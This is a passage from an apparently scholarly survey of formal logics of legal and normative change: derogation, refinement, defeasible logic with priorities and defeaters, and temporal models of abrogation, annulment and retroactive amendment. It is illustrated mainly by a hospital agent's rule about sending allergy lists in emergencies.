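The hospital's patch is a permission, and neither operation adds permissions directly. Maranhão and colleagues distinguish a weak permission, which is the absence of a ban, from a strong one, which follows from explicit permissions and obligations. An agent that refuses whatever no rule expressly allows needs strong permissions. To compute them, one adds at most one explicit permission at a time to the obligations, because being free to do either of two things does not mean being free to do both.

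Stolpe uses derogation to explain how a permission affects the bans around it. His example is Norway's personal information act, which prohibits processing personal information in general and then lists exceptions, including consent and the vital interests of the person concerned. The vital interests exception is close to the ambulance crew's case. He represents such a code as a set G of mandatory norms and a set P of explicit permissions. Each permission in P derogates the corresponding ban from G, and the actions this frees are called *exemptions*. If G contains (d, ¬s) and P contains (d ∧ e, s), derogation removes the ban on sending in an emergency, and sending becomes an exemption. The staff no longer have to remember to contract before they add the permission. They still have to make the permission cover more detailed emergencies, for the reason already given.

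Some permissions, such as constitutional rights, don't override existing bans but prevent future ones. Stolpe calls these *antithetic permissions*. An action is antithetically permitted if forbidding it would indirectly forbid something that the code explicitly permits. Suppose the hospital allows staff to send patient data in an emergency but requires anyone who does so to notify the ward. If a later rule banned notifying the ward in emergencies, staff could not send the data without breaking a rule. Notifying the ward is therefore antithetically permitted, although no rule forbade it. By checking for such cases, the hospital could see when a new rule would undo an old exception. Stolpe proved that an antithetic permission becomes an ordinary exemption as soon as someone adds the conflicting ban.

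### Narrowing a norm by a named exception

Derogation chooses among remainders without information about which exception the staff had in mind. In 2001, Juliano Maranhão proposed an operation called *refinement* that takes the exception as part of its input. It replaces a norm with a weaker version that applies only when the exceptional factor is absent.

For a written list, refinement first splits the norm in two. Let the factor be a ∧ e, where a means, as before, that the item is an allergy list, and e means that there is an emergency. The hospital adds two consequences of rule 2 to its list, the ban on patient data when the factor is present and the ban when it is absent. It then contracts by rule 2 but must keep the half in which the factor is absent. Rule 2 can be derived from the enlarged list directly or from the two halves by cases. The contraction has to block both derivations, so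 it deletes rule 2 and the half in which the factor is present. The remaining norm is (d ∧ ¬(a ∧ e), ¬s), which is the narrowed rule that the staff wanted. This does not revive the ban on Tuesdays, because the list contains no separate norm about Tuesdays.

The operation needs basic output or something stronger. Under simple-minded output, the two halves do not imply rule 2, so the contraction would delete rule 2 but keep both halves, and the agent would still refuse the ambulance crew.

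Refinement determines which exception to make, but people still have to name the factor correctly. The narrowed norm also applies only when the facts establish that the factor is absent. If an advertiser requests an allergy list and nobody has recorded whether there is an emergency, no ban follows, even under basic output. For narrowing to be safe, the hospital has to record the absence of an emergency for ordinary requests, which the original rule 2 did not require.

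### Changing the definition or the prohibition

The hospital example has so far left out rule 1, which is constitutive. It could be written as the pair (a, d) and chained to rule 2 by reusable output, but the output would then include d as an obligation, as if staff had a duty to make allergy lists into patient data. Maranhão and colleagues avoid this by keeping definitions in a separate set. They first apply the definitions to the facts, then apply the regulative rules to the facts and the resulting classifications. Only the output of this second step consists of obligations and permissions. *Dynamic context logic and its application to norm change* instead uses a modal logic of context, which also covers classificatory rules alongside permissions and obligations.

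Definitions and regulative rules can conflict when combined, even if neither set contains a conflict alone. Maranhão and colleagues call a regulative set *consistent* if it produces no contradictory demands, and a combination of definitions and regulative rules *coherent* if the two together produce none. Both notions depend on the facts at hand, so judging a code in general requires choosing which facts to test. As a compromise, they test each condition that the rules explicitly mention. Testing every imaginable combination of facts would reject any code with opposite commands for unrelated conditions, such as the volunteer's two commitments, while testing with no facts would accept a code that both requires and forbids the same act under the same condition.

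The earlier case of police access to stored phone messages shows both the conflict and a weakness of that test. The code has three definitions:

- A stored message counts as communication.
- A stored message counts as data.
- Data counts as property.

The code's regulative rules permit officers to access property with a search order and forbid it without one. They also permit access to communications with an interception order and forbid it without one. Every condition mentioned in the rules passes the test, so the code counts as coherent. But officers who hold a search order and no interception order are both permitted and forbidden to read the messages. An editor who tested only the written conditions would miss this conflict.

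Deleting any one of five rules removes the contradiction, but the choice of rule changes the outcome for the messages and for everything else that the deleted rule governed.

| Change | May officers with only a search order read the messages? | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "messages are data" | No | Messages escape every other rule about data |
| Delete "messages are communication" | Yes | Messages lose every other protection for communications |
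| Delete "data is property" | No | A search order no longer covers any stored data |
| Delete the power to search property | No | No express power to search anything under a search order |
| Delete the ban on interception without an order | Yes | No ban on intercepting any communication |
| Narrow the search power to exclude messages | No | None among these rules |

Brazil's Superior Court of Justice made the first two changes in turn, and Germany's Constitutional Court chose the second, partly because the person under investigation could have destroyed the data. Courts have a clear reason to prefer changing a definition to deleting a prohibition, since deleting either regulative rule affects cases far from the dispute. Narrowing the search power avoids this but makes the rule longer.

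Sometimes deleting one rule is not enough. In a variation by Maranhão and colleagues, a single general order authorises both searches of property and interception of communications. The legislature then withdraws the permission to read stored messages. Officers had that permission through both the power over property and the power over communications, so the contraction must block both routes, and there are six minimal ways to do so. Deleting both powers would leave the police unable to search anything. Deleting both classifications of a message would leave open what a message legally is. The survey's preferred contraction deletes "messages are data" and the power to access communications, which changes both the definitions and the regulative rules. But a general order then no longer authorises officers to intercept a live call. Narrowing the power over communications to exclude stored messages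 would avoid this loss, but as of 2022 the theory had no formal characterisation of either refinement or revision for combined sets.

The formal theory allows all these cuts without ranking them. Maranhão and colleagues look for criteria in a distinction that Makinson and van der Torre drew between keeping as many rules as possible and keeping as many obligations as possible. The norms "do A", "if A, do B" and "if B, do not do A" contradict one another when chained. Keeping the last two preserves more rules but creates no obligation, because nothing triggers them. Keeping only the first preserves fewer rules but creates an obligation to do A. Changes to definitions tend to preserve rules and lose obligations. Deleting the hospital's rule 1, for example, leaves all the duties about patient data in place, but they no longer apply to allergy lists. The survey suggests balancing the two aims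 and also weighing the values behind the rules, such as privacy against public safety.

All the operations so far use *unconstrained* output, which handles violations badly. Suppose staff must not send patient data, must notify the patient if they do send it, and must not notify the patient if they do not. Someone sends the data anyway. Reusable output still includes the duty not to send and treats it as a fact, so staff must both notify and not notify the patient. *Constrained output* avoids this by using only the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the facts. Here it drops the broken ban and keeps the duty to notify. In other cases several such sets remain, and the user must choose between following only the obligations they all share and accepting those of any one set. That choice makes contraction and revision much more cumbersome, and in 2022 Maranhão and colleagues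 listed extending their methods to constrained output as an open problem.

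## Keeping the rule and overriding it: defeaters, priorities and narrowed conditions

Contraction deletes a rule when an exception appears and refinement rewrites it, both on the assumption that the rule was too broad. Guido Governatori, Antonino Rotolo, Francesco Olivieri, Matteo Cristani and others who model legal reasoning on computers assume instead that most rules describe the normal case, and that the people who wrote them could never have listed every exception. On this view, the hospital's ban on sending patient data was never mistaken, and the staff should keep it unchanged and add something that blocks its effect when an ambulance crew needs an allergy list.

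Governatori and Rotolo, in *Changing Legal Systems*, describe derogation as adding exceptions to a norm. For example, a national norm stays in the code while a regional norm leads to a different conclusion within one region. Stolpe's derogation instead removes part of the national norm. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences*, give a practical reason for leaving rules unchanged. A lawyer cannot rewrite a statute for a client, but she can argue that another norm prevails over it in the case at hand.

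### How defeasible logic reaches a conclusion

Both papers use *defeasible logic*, a rule-based logic that grew out of work by the philosopher Donald Nute in the 1980s. A theory in this logic has five parts:

- *Facts* are statements that nobody disputes in the case, such as a, "the requested item is an allergy list", and e, "there is an emergency".
- *Strict rules*, written with →, have no exceptions. Rule 1 can be the strict rule a → d, where d again means that the item is patient data.
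- *Defeasible rules*, written with ⇒, hold unless a contrary rule blocks them. Rule 2 becomes d ⇒ ¬m, where m means that staff may send the item outside and ¬m that they must not.
- *Defeaters*, written with ⇝, can block a contrary conclusion but cannot establish one of their own.
- The *superiority relation*, written with >, states which of two conflicting rules prevails. It must not run in a circle.

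A statement q follows *definitely* if the facts and strict rules alone yield it. Otherwise it follows *defeasibly* if it passes three tests:

1. The opposite of q does not follow definitely.
2. There is a strict or defeasible rule for q whose conditions all hold.
3. Every rule for the opposite of q, defeaters included, either has a condition that demonstrably fails or ranks below a strict or defeasible rule for q whose conditions all hold.

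On day 5 the facts are a and e. Rule 1 yields d, so the condition of rule 2 holds. There is no rule for m, so the third test has nothing to check. The agent therefore concludes ¬m and refuses.

A condition "demonstrably fails" when the logic can show that no proof of it exists. This is trivial to show if no fact or rule supports e, so an unrecorded emergency counts as a failed condition, just like one that the facts exclude. If the only rule for p is the circular rule p ⇒ p, the logic can neither prove p nor show that p is unprovable.

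When two rules for opposite conclusions both apply and neither ranks higher, each blocks the other and neither conclusion follows. Contradictory conclusions can therefore arise only from the facts and strict rules. The unresolved conflict leaves the agent without an answer, and its designers must decide what it does then. The time needed to compute every conclusion grows in proportion to the size of the theory, so an agent could recompute them all after each patch.

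The rule that outranks a counter-rule in the third test need not be the one that passed the second. Suppose the hospital also bans sending anything over an unencrypted line. One permission, for emergencies, outranks the ban on patient data, and another, for verified ambulance services, outranks the ban on unencrypted lines. Neither permission outranks both bans, but each ban is outranked by one of them, so the agent may send the list. Logicians call this *team defeat*. *An inclusion theorem for defeasible logics*, by Billington, Antoniou and colleagues, describes defeasible logic as a family of logics, some of which allow team defeat and some of which do not.

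They also differ over doubtful conditions. Suppose the dispatcher's log is evidence of an emergency, an unfamiliar phone number is evidence against one, and neither has priority over the other. Under the tests above, e fails, so the exception does not apply and the ban does. In an "ambiguity propagating" logic, the doubt carries over to the ban, which no longer follows. To choose between these logics, the hospital has to decide whether a disputed emergency is enough to lift the ban.

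### The hospital's exception in three forms

Governatori and Rotolo set three ways of writing an exception side by side. For the hospital they are:

- **A defeater.** Keep rule 2 and add a, e ⇝ m.
- **A stronger rule.** Keep rule 2, add rule 3 as a, e ⇒ m, and state that rule 3 > rule 2.
- **A narrowed condition.** Replace rule 2 with d, ¬e ⇒ ¬m and d, ¬a ⇒ ¬m. Two rules are necessary because a condition in this logic is a list of simple statements, with no "or".

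Applying the three tests to a request for an allergy list gives these results:

| Patch | Emergency established | Emergency ruled out | Nothing known about an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeater | no ban, no permission | banned | banned |
| Stronger rule | permitted | banned | banned |
| Narrowed condition | no ban, no permission | banned | no ban, no permission |

The defeater blocks rule 2 in an emergency, but no rule can then establish m. An agent that refuses anything the rules don't expressly allow would still turn the ambulance crew away. Only the stronger rule, rule 3, helps such an agent, and it depends on the stated priority over rule 2. Without that priority, the two rules block each other and the outcome is the same as with the defeater.

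In the last column, the narrowed condition has the same gap as refinement in input/output logic. When nobody has recorded anything about an emergency, ¬e has no support, so no ban follows. The second narrowed rule adds another gap, because applying it to an X-ray request also requires establishing that an X-ray is not an allergy list.

The hospital could close the first gap with a presumption, ⇒ ¬e, that there is no emergency unless something shows otherwise. If the emergency is a fact, the presumption fails the first test and the exception works. But if the agent infers the emergency from a dispatcher's message by a defeasible rule, that rule conflicts with the presumption and someone has to rank the two, so narrowing still requires a priority, which it was supposed to avoid.

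Both overriding forms avoid Stolpe's problem of bans that survive for emergencies on Tuesdays, because in defeasible logic such bans are not separate norms unless somebody writes them. Rule 3 applies to any emergency, whatever else the agent knows about the day. Neither form works if the drafters made rule 2 strict, because ¬m then follows definitely and no defeater or priority can block it.

### Exceptions kept outside a running norm

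*A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (Fornara, Roshankish and Colombetti, 2021) applies the same idea to norms that a program monitors while agents act. One norm in the model, T-Norm, requires anyone who enters Milan's limited-traffic area between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. to pay six euros within 24 hours. When a car enters, the program creates a duty with its own deadline for the car's owner, and later records whether the owner fulfilled or violated it.

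Exceptions can take effect at different points. An exception for ambulances stops the duty to pay from arising. Italian libraries may not lend a DVD until two years after its distribution, except to schoolteachers. The program has no information about the borrower when the prohibition begins, so this exception has to take effect later, by stopping the loan from counting as a violation. An unrelated event can also lift an existing duty. For example, someone who must stay home for 15 days after a positive Covid-19 test may leave if the house catches fire.

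Fornara and colleagues decided against writing such conditions into the norms, because that would change a norm in force while agents may be reasoning about it. Instead, their translation of every norm into executable rules includes the condition that no exception is on record. Each exception is a separate rule of higher priority, which runs first and records the exception. In effect, the translation narrows the norm once, in general terms, so later exceptions need no further edit to it. The program treats a missing record as meeting the condition, so nobody has to prove that there is no emergency, which avoids the gap in the narrowed form above.

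T-Norm treats a permission as an exception to a prohibition, rather than as a separate category, and an exemption as an exception to an obligation. A patch for the hospital would therefore work much like a defeater, except that it would leave a record for the agent to consult. It could also cover more than the staff expect, because T-Norm uses a reasoner that works out which actions imply others. Permission to transfer a product, for example, covers selling it and giving it away. An exception for sending allergy lists would likewise cover every method of sending in the hospital's vocabulary.

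Exceptions can themselves have exceptions, to any depth. Suppose the staff later decide that the emergency exception should not cover callers they cannot verify. In T-Norm, the new exception stops the old one, and the ban applies again. In defeasible logic, a rule 4 that forbids sending to unverified callers and ranks above rule 3 has the same effect. A defeater in place of rule 4 would block the permission, but rule 3 would still block the ban, because a defeater cannot serve as the stronger rule in the third test. The agent would then have no answer. Fornara and colleagues tested their mechanism in a Java prototype, translating the example norms by hand. The test shows that the mechanism runs but gives little evidence of how it would handle a rule base with thousands of exceptions.

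### Operations that add exceptions automatically

*Revising Nonmonotonic Theories* (Billington, Antoniou and colleagues, 1999) defines operations that produce exceptions from a description of the wanted result, so that people don't have to write them by hand. In Governatori and Rotolo's presentation, adding a conclusion means adding an unconditional rule for it and ranking that rule above every contrary one. If the opposite conclusion already follows, the operation leaves the theory unchanged. Contraction ensures that the conclusions in a given set no longer all follow together. For each conclusion in the set, it adds a defeater whose conditions are all the other members, and it lets no rule outrank these defeaters.

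The choice of set matters. Giving up ¬m alone adds a defeater with no conditions, which lifts the ban on all patient data at all times. Giving up a, e and ¬m together adds a, e ⇝ m, which is the hospital's patch, but also a, ¬m ⇝ ¬e and e, ¬m ⇝ ¬a. The two extra defeaters are harmless while a and e are facts. But if the agent has to infer the emergency from a dispatcher's message, the emergency follows only if the ban demonstrably fails, and the ban fails only if the emergency follows. The logic then settles neither question, so the agent can no longer conclude that there is an emergency. The staff would do better to keep only a, e ⇝ m.

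Billington and colleagues followed the AGM postulates as far as they could, but some postulates contradict the way defeasible logic works. The clearest case is inclusion, which requires that contraction add no conclusions. Suppose the hospital has adopted the stronger rule and the agent has inferred an emergency. If the staff withdraw that inference, the permission lapses and the ban returns, so giving up one conclusion adds another. Any logic in which exceptions can lapse will behave this way, so violating inclusion does not seem to be a defect.

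Meeting all the postulates can be worse than failing some. Governatori and Rotolo tried an operation that satisfies every AGM postulate for contraction. It replaces a theory with a list of its conclusions and removes the unwanted one. They applied it to a tax code with the rule that people with high incomes pay the top marginal rate, and to a taxpayer with a high income. Removing the statement that his income is high leaves a code in which everybody pays the top rate, whatever they earn.

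They also object that these operations start from conclusions, whereas legislators act on particular rules. Their alternative adds a defeater that ranks above one chosen rule and below all the other rules for the same conclusion. If the second hospital uses it against rule 2, its separate ban on sending allergy lists still applies, as it should when nobody has decided to lift that ban. Governatori and Rotolo think this suits derogation. It models repeal poorly, because the rule stays in the code, so they use rules with dates for repeal. *Temporalised Belief Revision in the Law*, by Tamargo, Martinez and colleagues, also uses rules with dates, and its operator can shorten the period in which a rule applies.

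In *Legal contractions*, Governatori, Rotolo and colleagues (2013) distinguish contraction by removing rules, by adding exceptions and by changing priorities. They note that deleting a legal conclusion sometimes requires changes to the intermediate conclusions behind it. In the hospital example, the intermediate conclusion is that an allergy list is patient data. If rule 1 were defeasible, the defeater a, e ⇝ ¬d would stop the refusal one step earlier. Like the earlier changes to rule 1, it would also affect the other duties about patient data.

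### Changing the priorities alone

Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues asked how much one can achieve by leaving both rules and facts fixed and changing only the superiority relation. One of their examples is an Italian couple who wanted medically assisted reproduction to avoid passing on cystic fibrosis. Italian law allowed it only in cases of sterility, and they were not sterile. In the formal version, one rule denies them treatment and another, drawn from medical practice in 15 EU countries, grants it. The Italian judge ranks the denial higher. The European Court of Human Rights reverses the ranking, and the couple succeed on the same rules and the same facts. (Changing only the facts is a further option, which Pasetto (2022), in *A Computational Framework for Formalizing Rules and Managing Changes in Normative Systems*, applies to measuring pledges between organisations. For the hospital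 it would mean misdescribing the request.)

Reversing a priority requires two rules to rank. On day 5 the hospital had no rule in favour of sending the list, so no ranking could have permitted it. More generally, no ranking can establish a conclusion if no chain of rules leads to it, or if every chain that does relies on both a statement and its opposite.

It can also be impossible to remove a conclusion by re-ranking rules, most obviously when no rule opposes the conclusion or any step leading to it. The opposing rules may also be unable to apply at the same time. Suppose staff may grant a request on either of two grounds, but the first fails for calls made during the day and the second for calls made at night. One rule implies that the call came during the day, another implies that it came at night, and neither has priority. Whichever rule staff rank higher, one of the grounds still holds,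 so no ranking removes the permission.

Governatori and colleagues proved that deciding whether a suitable ranking exists is *NP-complete*. Checking a proposed ranking is quick, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a question about priorities. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each offering three alternatives, and the problem is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies at least one alternative in every clause. In the translation, a conclusion p disappears only if the ranking makes at least one alternative in every clause follow. Since a statement and its opposite cannot both follow, such a ranking exists exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment, and p is irremovable when it has none. (The paper gives formulas that are always true as its example of irremovable conclusions, but by its proof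 the example should be unsatisfiable formulas.) The difficulty matters for large rule bases in which many conflicts affect one another, but not for a hospital with only a handful.

Governatori and colleagues then checked their operations against AGM:

| Postulate | Contraction by priorities | Revision by priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | holds | holds |
| Success | fails | holds |
| Inclusion | fails | holds |
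| Vacuity | holds | holds |
| Recovery | fails | does not apply |
| Consistency | does not apply | holds |
| Extensionality | holds | holds |
| The two supplementary postulates | fail | fail |

Revision does better than contraction partly because its definition covers only cases where a chain to the new conclusion exists. Contraction fails the success postulate because, as just described, some conclusions cannot be removed.

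The other failures mostly come from conclusions that have more than one possible ground. Suppose a permission could rest on an emergency or on the patient's consent, each opposed by a contrary rule, and currently rests on the emergency. Contraction drops the priority that supports the emergency. Adding the permission back may instead rank consent above the rule against it, which restores the permission on a different ground but does not restore the original theory. Recovery therefore fails, and the Levi identity fails for much the same reason. Governatori and colleagues point out that a record of the operations would let an editor return to the original theory, which for a hospital means keeping the old version of the list.

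The supplementary postulates face the same difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Defeasible Reasoning*, revising by "A and B" should match revising by A and then adding B, provided that B is compatible with the first result. With priorities, an editor who handles A and B together may use one ground for both, while separate revisions may use two different grounds. *Declarative Representation of Revision Strategies* develops another logic with exceptions and writes the strategies for resolving conflicts as formulas. It reports that almost all the AGM revision postulates are invalid in that logic and does not treat this as a problem.

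More than one change of priorities can produce the intended result. In one of the 2012 examples, adding a single priority changes the status of five statements, while adding two priorities elsewhere changes only three, so the smallest edit is again not the one that changes the fewest answers. Another example has two rules for a conclusion and two against it, with each supporting rule outranking one opposing rule. To reverse the outcome, an editor can rank one opposing rule above both supporting rules, or rank each opposing rule above a different supporting rule. The first method generally needs fewer changes. But if a later rule defeats the top-ranked opposing rule, the editor has to start again, whereas the second method needs only one more priority.

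None of these operations distinguishes priorities that are open to argument from those that are not. Governatori and colleagues want to protect some priorities, such as those the legislator has expressly set, but they leave the method to later work. Without such protection, a program searching for a ranking that would release the allergy list might reverse a priority that the hospital's managers set deliberately.

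## Dating the change: abrogation, annulment and retroactive amendment

The hospital adopts its patch on day 10, five days after the refusal that prompted it. Contraction, derogation and overriding each turn one rule base into another, but none of them determines whether the new rule base also governs the old refusal. Some logicians and legal theorists therefore hold that an amendment needs two dates, the day it is made and the day it takes effect. Lawyers call a change *ex nunc* ("from now") if it applies only from the day it is made, and *ex tunc* ("from then") if it also applies to earlier events.

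### Where undated revision fails

Governatori and Rotolo first tried to distinguish annulment from abrogation without using dates, through belief revision in defeasible logic. In the first part of *Changing Legal Systems* (2008), they found that this worked only partially, and they reached the same negative conclusion in a 2010 journal article.

Their counterexamples start from the fact A and the rules A ⇒ B and B ⇒ C. Annulling A ⇒ B should remove both B and C, because C has no other support. An editor who removes only B from the list of conclusions leaves C on it. The editor could instead remove B and everything that follows from it, but if the code also contains the rule A ⇒ C, this removes C even though a rule that nobody annulled supports it. In a hospital, A might be a request for patient data, B a refusal and C an entry in the ward's register. If a separate rule requires an entry for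 every request, annulling the refusal rule should not erase the entry.

Working on rules avoids this mistake. The defeater described earlier, which outranks only one chosen rule, gives the right answer in both cases but leaves the annulled rule in the code. Deleting the rule gives the same answers and removes it from the code, so Governatori and Rotolo accept deletion as a model of annulment. But deletion cannot also model abrogation, because it removes B and C even if they held before the repeal and should survive it.

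An abrogation may also have to cancel some past effects and keep others. Suppose a 2006 rule classes anyone with an annual income below 5,000 euros as needy, and another gives needy people free council housing. In 2007 the legislature retroactively abrogates the first rule, lowers the limit to 3,000 euros and grants needy people medical aid. Jurists may argue that a tenant who earns 4,000 euros keeps the house but no longer counts as needy, because the tenant would otherwise also receive medical aid.

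Governatori and Rotolo define an operation for this pattern. It blocks B with a defeater, introduces a stand-in B′, and copies every rule that uses B, replacing B with B′. The tenant stops being needy, but the copied housing rule still provides the house. The operation has to run before the medical aid rule enters the code, or it will copy that rule too. As printed, the rule for B′ has no conditions, so the copies apply even to people the old rule never covered. Governatori and Rotolo themselves object that the operation always blocks B, whereas some abrogations should leave B standing as well. They therefore suggest deleting the old rule and adding back, one by one, the conclusions that should survive, which someone has to list.

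Retroactive changes cause a deeper problem. Suppose the original code T₀ contains only the fact A. One amendment adds A ⇒ B and B ⇒ C with effect from T₀, and a later one removes A ⇒ B, also with effect from T₀. Whether B held at T₀ then depends on when one asks. It did not before the amendments, did after the first, and did not after the second. Undoing the later changes, correcting T₀ and then redoing them does not help, because there was never a single version of T₀ to correct. This argument applies to any method that keeps only one code for each date, regardless of the details of defeasible logic.

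### One timeline inside another

In the second part of *Changing Legal Systems*, Governatori and Rotolo replace the single code with a series of versions, which they call *repositories*. The versions follow one another along an outer timeline, and each has an inner timeline that covers the past and future according to the law of that date. A retroactive amendment creates a new version with a different past and leaves the older versions unchanged.

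The resulting logic, *temporal defeasible logic*, attaches times to statements, rules and versions. In a hypothetical tax law, a rule in force from 1 January sets a top rate of 50 per cent for anyone whose income for the previous year has passed $100,000 by 31 January. The rate is computed on 28 February. On 15 February the legislature lowers it to 30 per cent. An employee passes the threshold on 4 January. If she files her return on 20 January, the logic gives 50 per cent, and if she files after 15 February, it gives 30 per cent. The rates differ because a different version of the law applies, although her income and the relevant dates are the same.

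Each item is either *transient*, holding at one moment only, or *persistent*, holding until something ends it. An item can persist along either timeline, so nobody has to re-enter the whole code for each new version. Answering a question requires a version date and a date within that version. The logic collects everything in the version, including what has carried over from earlier ones, keeps the rules in force on the second date, and checks whether their conditions hold at the times specified in the rules.

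Priorities between rules can also depend on the date. In January 2007, water restrictions in South East Queensland forbade watering gardens, except that odd-numbered houses could water on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays and even-numbered houses on Wednesdays, Fridays and Sundays. Governatori and Rotolo represent this with one ban and two permissions, and the day determines how each permission ranks against the ban.

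Amendments are themselves rules in this system. A *meta-rule* has another rule as its conclusion, for example "if the ethics board objects, rule 2 is void from day 10". It has conditions, a date and a place in the priority order, so a stronger meta-rule can defeat it. *Norm Modifications in Defeasible Logic*, by Governatori, Palmirani and colleagues, presents an early form of the system that used meta-rules to annul rules, derogate from them, or replace them in whole or in part. An amendment could depend on an event that might never happen and still take effect from a date before that event. The paper also lists pairs of amendments that conflict. If one editor annuls rule 2 and another rewrites its conditions with effect from the same day, the priority order determines which amendment applies. Amendments with different dates do not conflict in this sense.

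### The day-5 refusal, seen from day 10

Let r stand for rule 2, the hospital's ban on sending patient data outside. Governatori and Rotolo write rᵗ@t′ for the content of r at time t according to the version of t′. Here r⁵@5 is the ban, so the agent was right to refuse on day 5 under that day's rules, and no later amendment changes this. An amendment can change only r⁵@10, the rule for day 5 according to the version of day 10.

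Suppose, for simplicity, that the hospital gives up rule 2 altogether on day 10. It can do so in at least three ways:

| Change made on day 10 | r⁵@10 | The day-5 refusal, seen from day 10 | A day-5 request that staff first record on day 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrogate rule 2 from day 10 | the ban | correct | banned |
| Abrogate rule 2 from day 1 | void | stands as an effect already obtained | no ban |
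| Annul rule 2 from day 1 | empty | loses its basis | no ban |

Backdated abrogation, in the middle row, produces what some lawyers call *ghost norms*. The rule has no period of validity left, but conclusions already drawn from it still stand.

The narrower patch the staff wanted can have the same two dates. In the 2005 system, derogation adds a rule with the old conditions, some extra ones and a different result, together with a defeater that blocks the old result. For example, it could lower an Italian tax rate of 30 per cent to 25 per cent for residents of Emilia-Romagna. For the hospital, this means using the stronger rule and the defeater from the previous section together, and the stronger rule still needs its priority over rule 2. If the derogation counts from day 1, the version of day 10 permits sending the list on day 5, but if it counts from day 10, the refusal remains correct.

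### Which effects carry over

Abrogation and annulment from the same date differ only in what happens to earlier conclusions. *Back to the future* (Governatori, Rotolo and colleagues, 2007) proposed that annulment should stop conclusions from passing between versions, and the 2008 paper supplied the technical details. An abrogation sets the rule to the *void rule*, which still exists but has no effects. An annulment sets it to the *empty rule*, which amounts to removing it from the version. A conclusion may pass from an older version to a newer one only if the rule that produced it still exists there, possibly as a void rule, so the refusal survives abrogation but not annulment.

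Indirect effects take more work to undo. Suppose the hospital puts an ambulance service on a watch list whenever the rules forbid one of its requests, and requires manual approval for every later request from a listed service. It also requires manual approval for services with an expired licence. Annulling rule 2 removes the finding that the rules forbade the request, but the watch-list rule is still valid and its condition held on day 5. The service would therefore stay on the list, although the only reason for listing it was a ban that no longer counts.

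Governatori and Rotolo close this gap by adding a marker for each conclusion that may depend on the annulled rule. Copies of the later rules pass the marker from one conclusion to the next, and defeaters block every marked conclusion. The marker spreads from the refusal to the watch-list entry and then to the manual approval. But if the service's licence has expired, a further rule keeps the marker off the manual approval, so the approval stands. This is the result that the earlier example with A ⇒ C required.

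Annulling one rule can add several new rules for each rule that depends on it. As of 2017, nobody had studied whether a program can always reach an answer in the general temporal system.

### Revision with dates attached

Rotolo later softened the negative conclusion about belief revision. *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory in Defeasible Logic* (2010) shows that, under some restrictions, base revision applied to defeasible logic or a similar system can capture significant aspects of annulment, abrogation and derogation. It does not show that revision without dates handles every retroactive change.

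Other approaches keep AGM-style revision and attach times to the rules. *An axiomatic characterization of temporalised belief revision in the law* (Tamargo, Martinez and colleagues, 2019) gives each rule a time interval. When a new norm contradicts old ones, the paper's revision operator removes rules or adjusts their intervals. The operator has its own representation theorem. Moguillansky, Martinez and colleagues (2024) separate the interval in which a norm is in force from the interval in which it produces effects, so revision can change either one.

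These operators address Governatori and Rotolo's criticism that revision ignores time, and they keep the guarantees that postulates provide. But an interval limits when a rule applies, not which requests it covers. Ending rule 2's interval on day 9 would lift its restriction on all patient data from day 10 onward, just as abrogating the rule would. The hospital still needs a narrower condition or a priority to make an exception only for emergencies.

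### Rules that expire

A cautious hospital might adopt its patch for 30 days and then review it. In *Changes to Temporary Norms*, Cristani, Olivieri and Rotolo (2017) treat a temporary rule like this as a persistent one with an abrogation scheduled for its expiry date. They show that a program can make this translation in time proportional to the number of statements.

Moving the expiry date is more complicated. An Italian government decree lapses after 60 days unless parliament converts it into law, and a law that replaces the decree usually begins by making it expire earlier. When an Italian region receives too few admissible applications for a funding call, it often extends the deadline. In each case, the legislature or region has to decide whether to change the dates of the rule, its effects or both.

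In two of the paper's examples, an amendment extends a rule's effects but not the time allowed to qualify for them. In the first, a law lets people fish in ponds without a licence from January to June 2016, provided that they obtain one by the end of June. Because the licensing offices are slow, the government allows unlicensed fishing until the end of July but keeps the June deadline for applications. In the second, a three-month decree lets companies reduce their monthly tax payments if they declare a need in the first month. A three-month extension covers only companies that have already declared a need.

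Cristani and colleagues define four operations, each of which moves a rule's expiry later or earlier and either abrogates or annuls the rule between the two dates. (The printed formulas for changing the duration appear to be swapped, since they add time for an earlier expiry and subtract it for an extension.) The hospital would face the same choice if its temporary patch required ambulance services to register before they could receive allergy lists. When extending the patch, it would have to specify whether new services could register or only those already registered could continue.

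### Who may change the rules, and how far back

Legal systems also regulate amendment itself. In *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?*, King, Dignum and Jonker treat the power to amend as a constitutive rule, such as "a majority vote counts as a change of the rules". Their model has the same two timelines. Unlike Governatori and Rotolo's meta-rules, their rules of change can depend on earlier versions or on what an amendment would do if it took effect.

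They use this to model the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids making people criminals retroactively. In a simplified history of British tax law, the government first taxes all residents who belong to business partnerships, including partnerships in Jersey. It then retroactively exempts partners in foreign firms, partly reverses the exemption, and finally tries to restore the original rule with effect from the beginning. The restoration fails because it would impose a past duty on a partner in a Jersey firm who had none under the previous version, which the model treats as criminalising him. The repeal of the intermediate rule, voted at the same time, creates no new duty, so it succeeds and leaves the code with no tax rule. An editor who replaces one rule with another would do better to make the deletion and the addition succeed or fail together.

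Other cases concern the power to amend. Suppose a parliament votes to remove the rule that allows it to remove rules, with effect from the beginning. If the vote succeeded, parliament would never have had the power to remove the rule. The model avoids the contradiction by giving the vote no effect, and otherwise selects the history in which as many amendments as possible succeed. In another case, parliament requires people to paint their fences white, and someone builds a fence. The monarch then retroactively repeals the requirement, and parliament retroactively withdraws the monarch's power to repeal rules. This undoes the monarch's repeal and restores the duty to paint the fence.

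The same could happen to the hospital's patch. If managers decide that the person who approved the emergency exception had no authority to do so, the latest version's account of the past will no longer include the exception or any later changes that depended on it. King and colleagues can make amendments conditional on their retroactive effects, but they leave rules that block all retroactive change, such as the US Constitution's ban on ex post facto laws, for later work.

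### Recording versions and decisions

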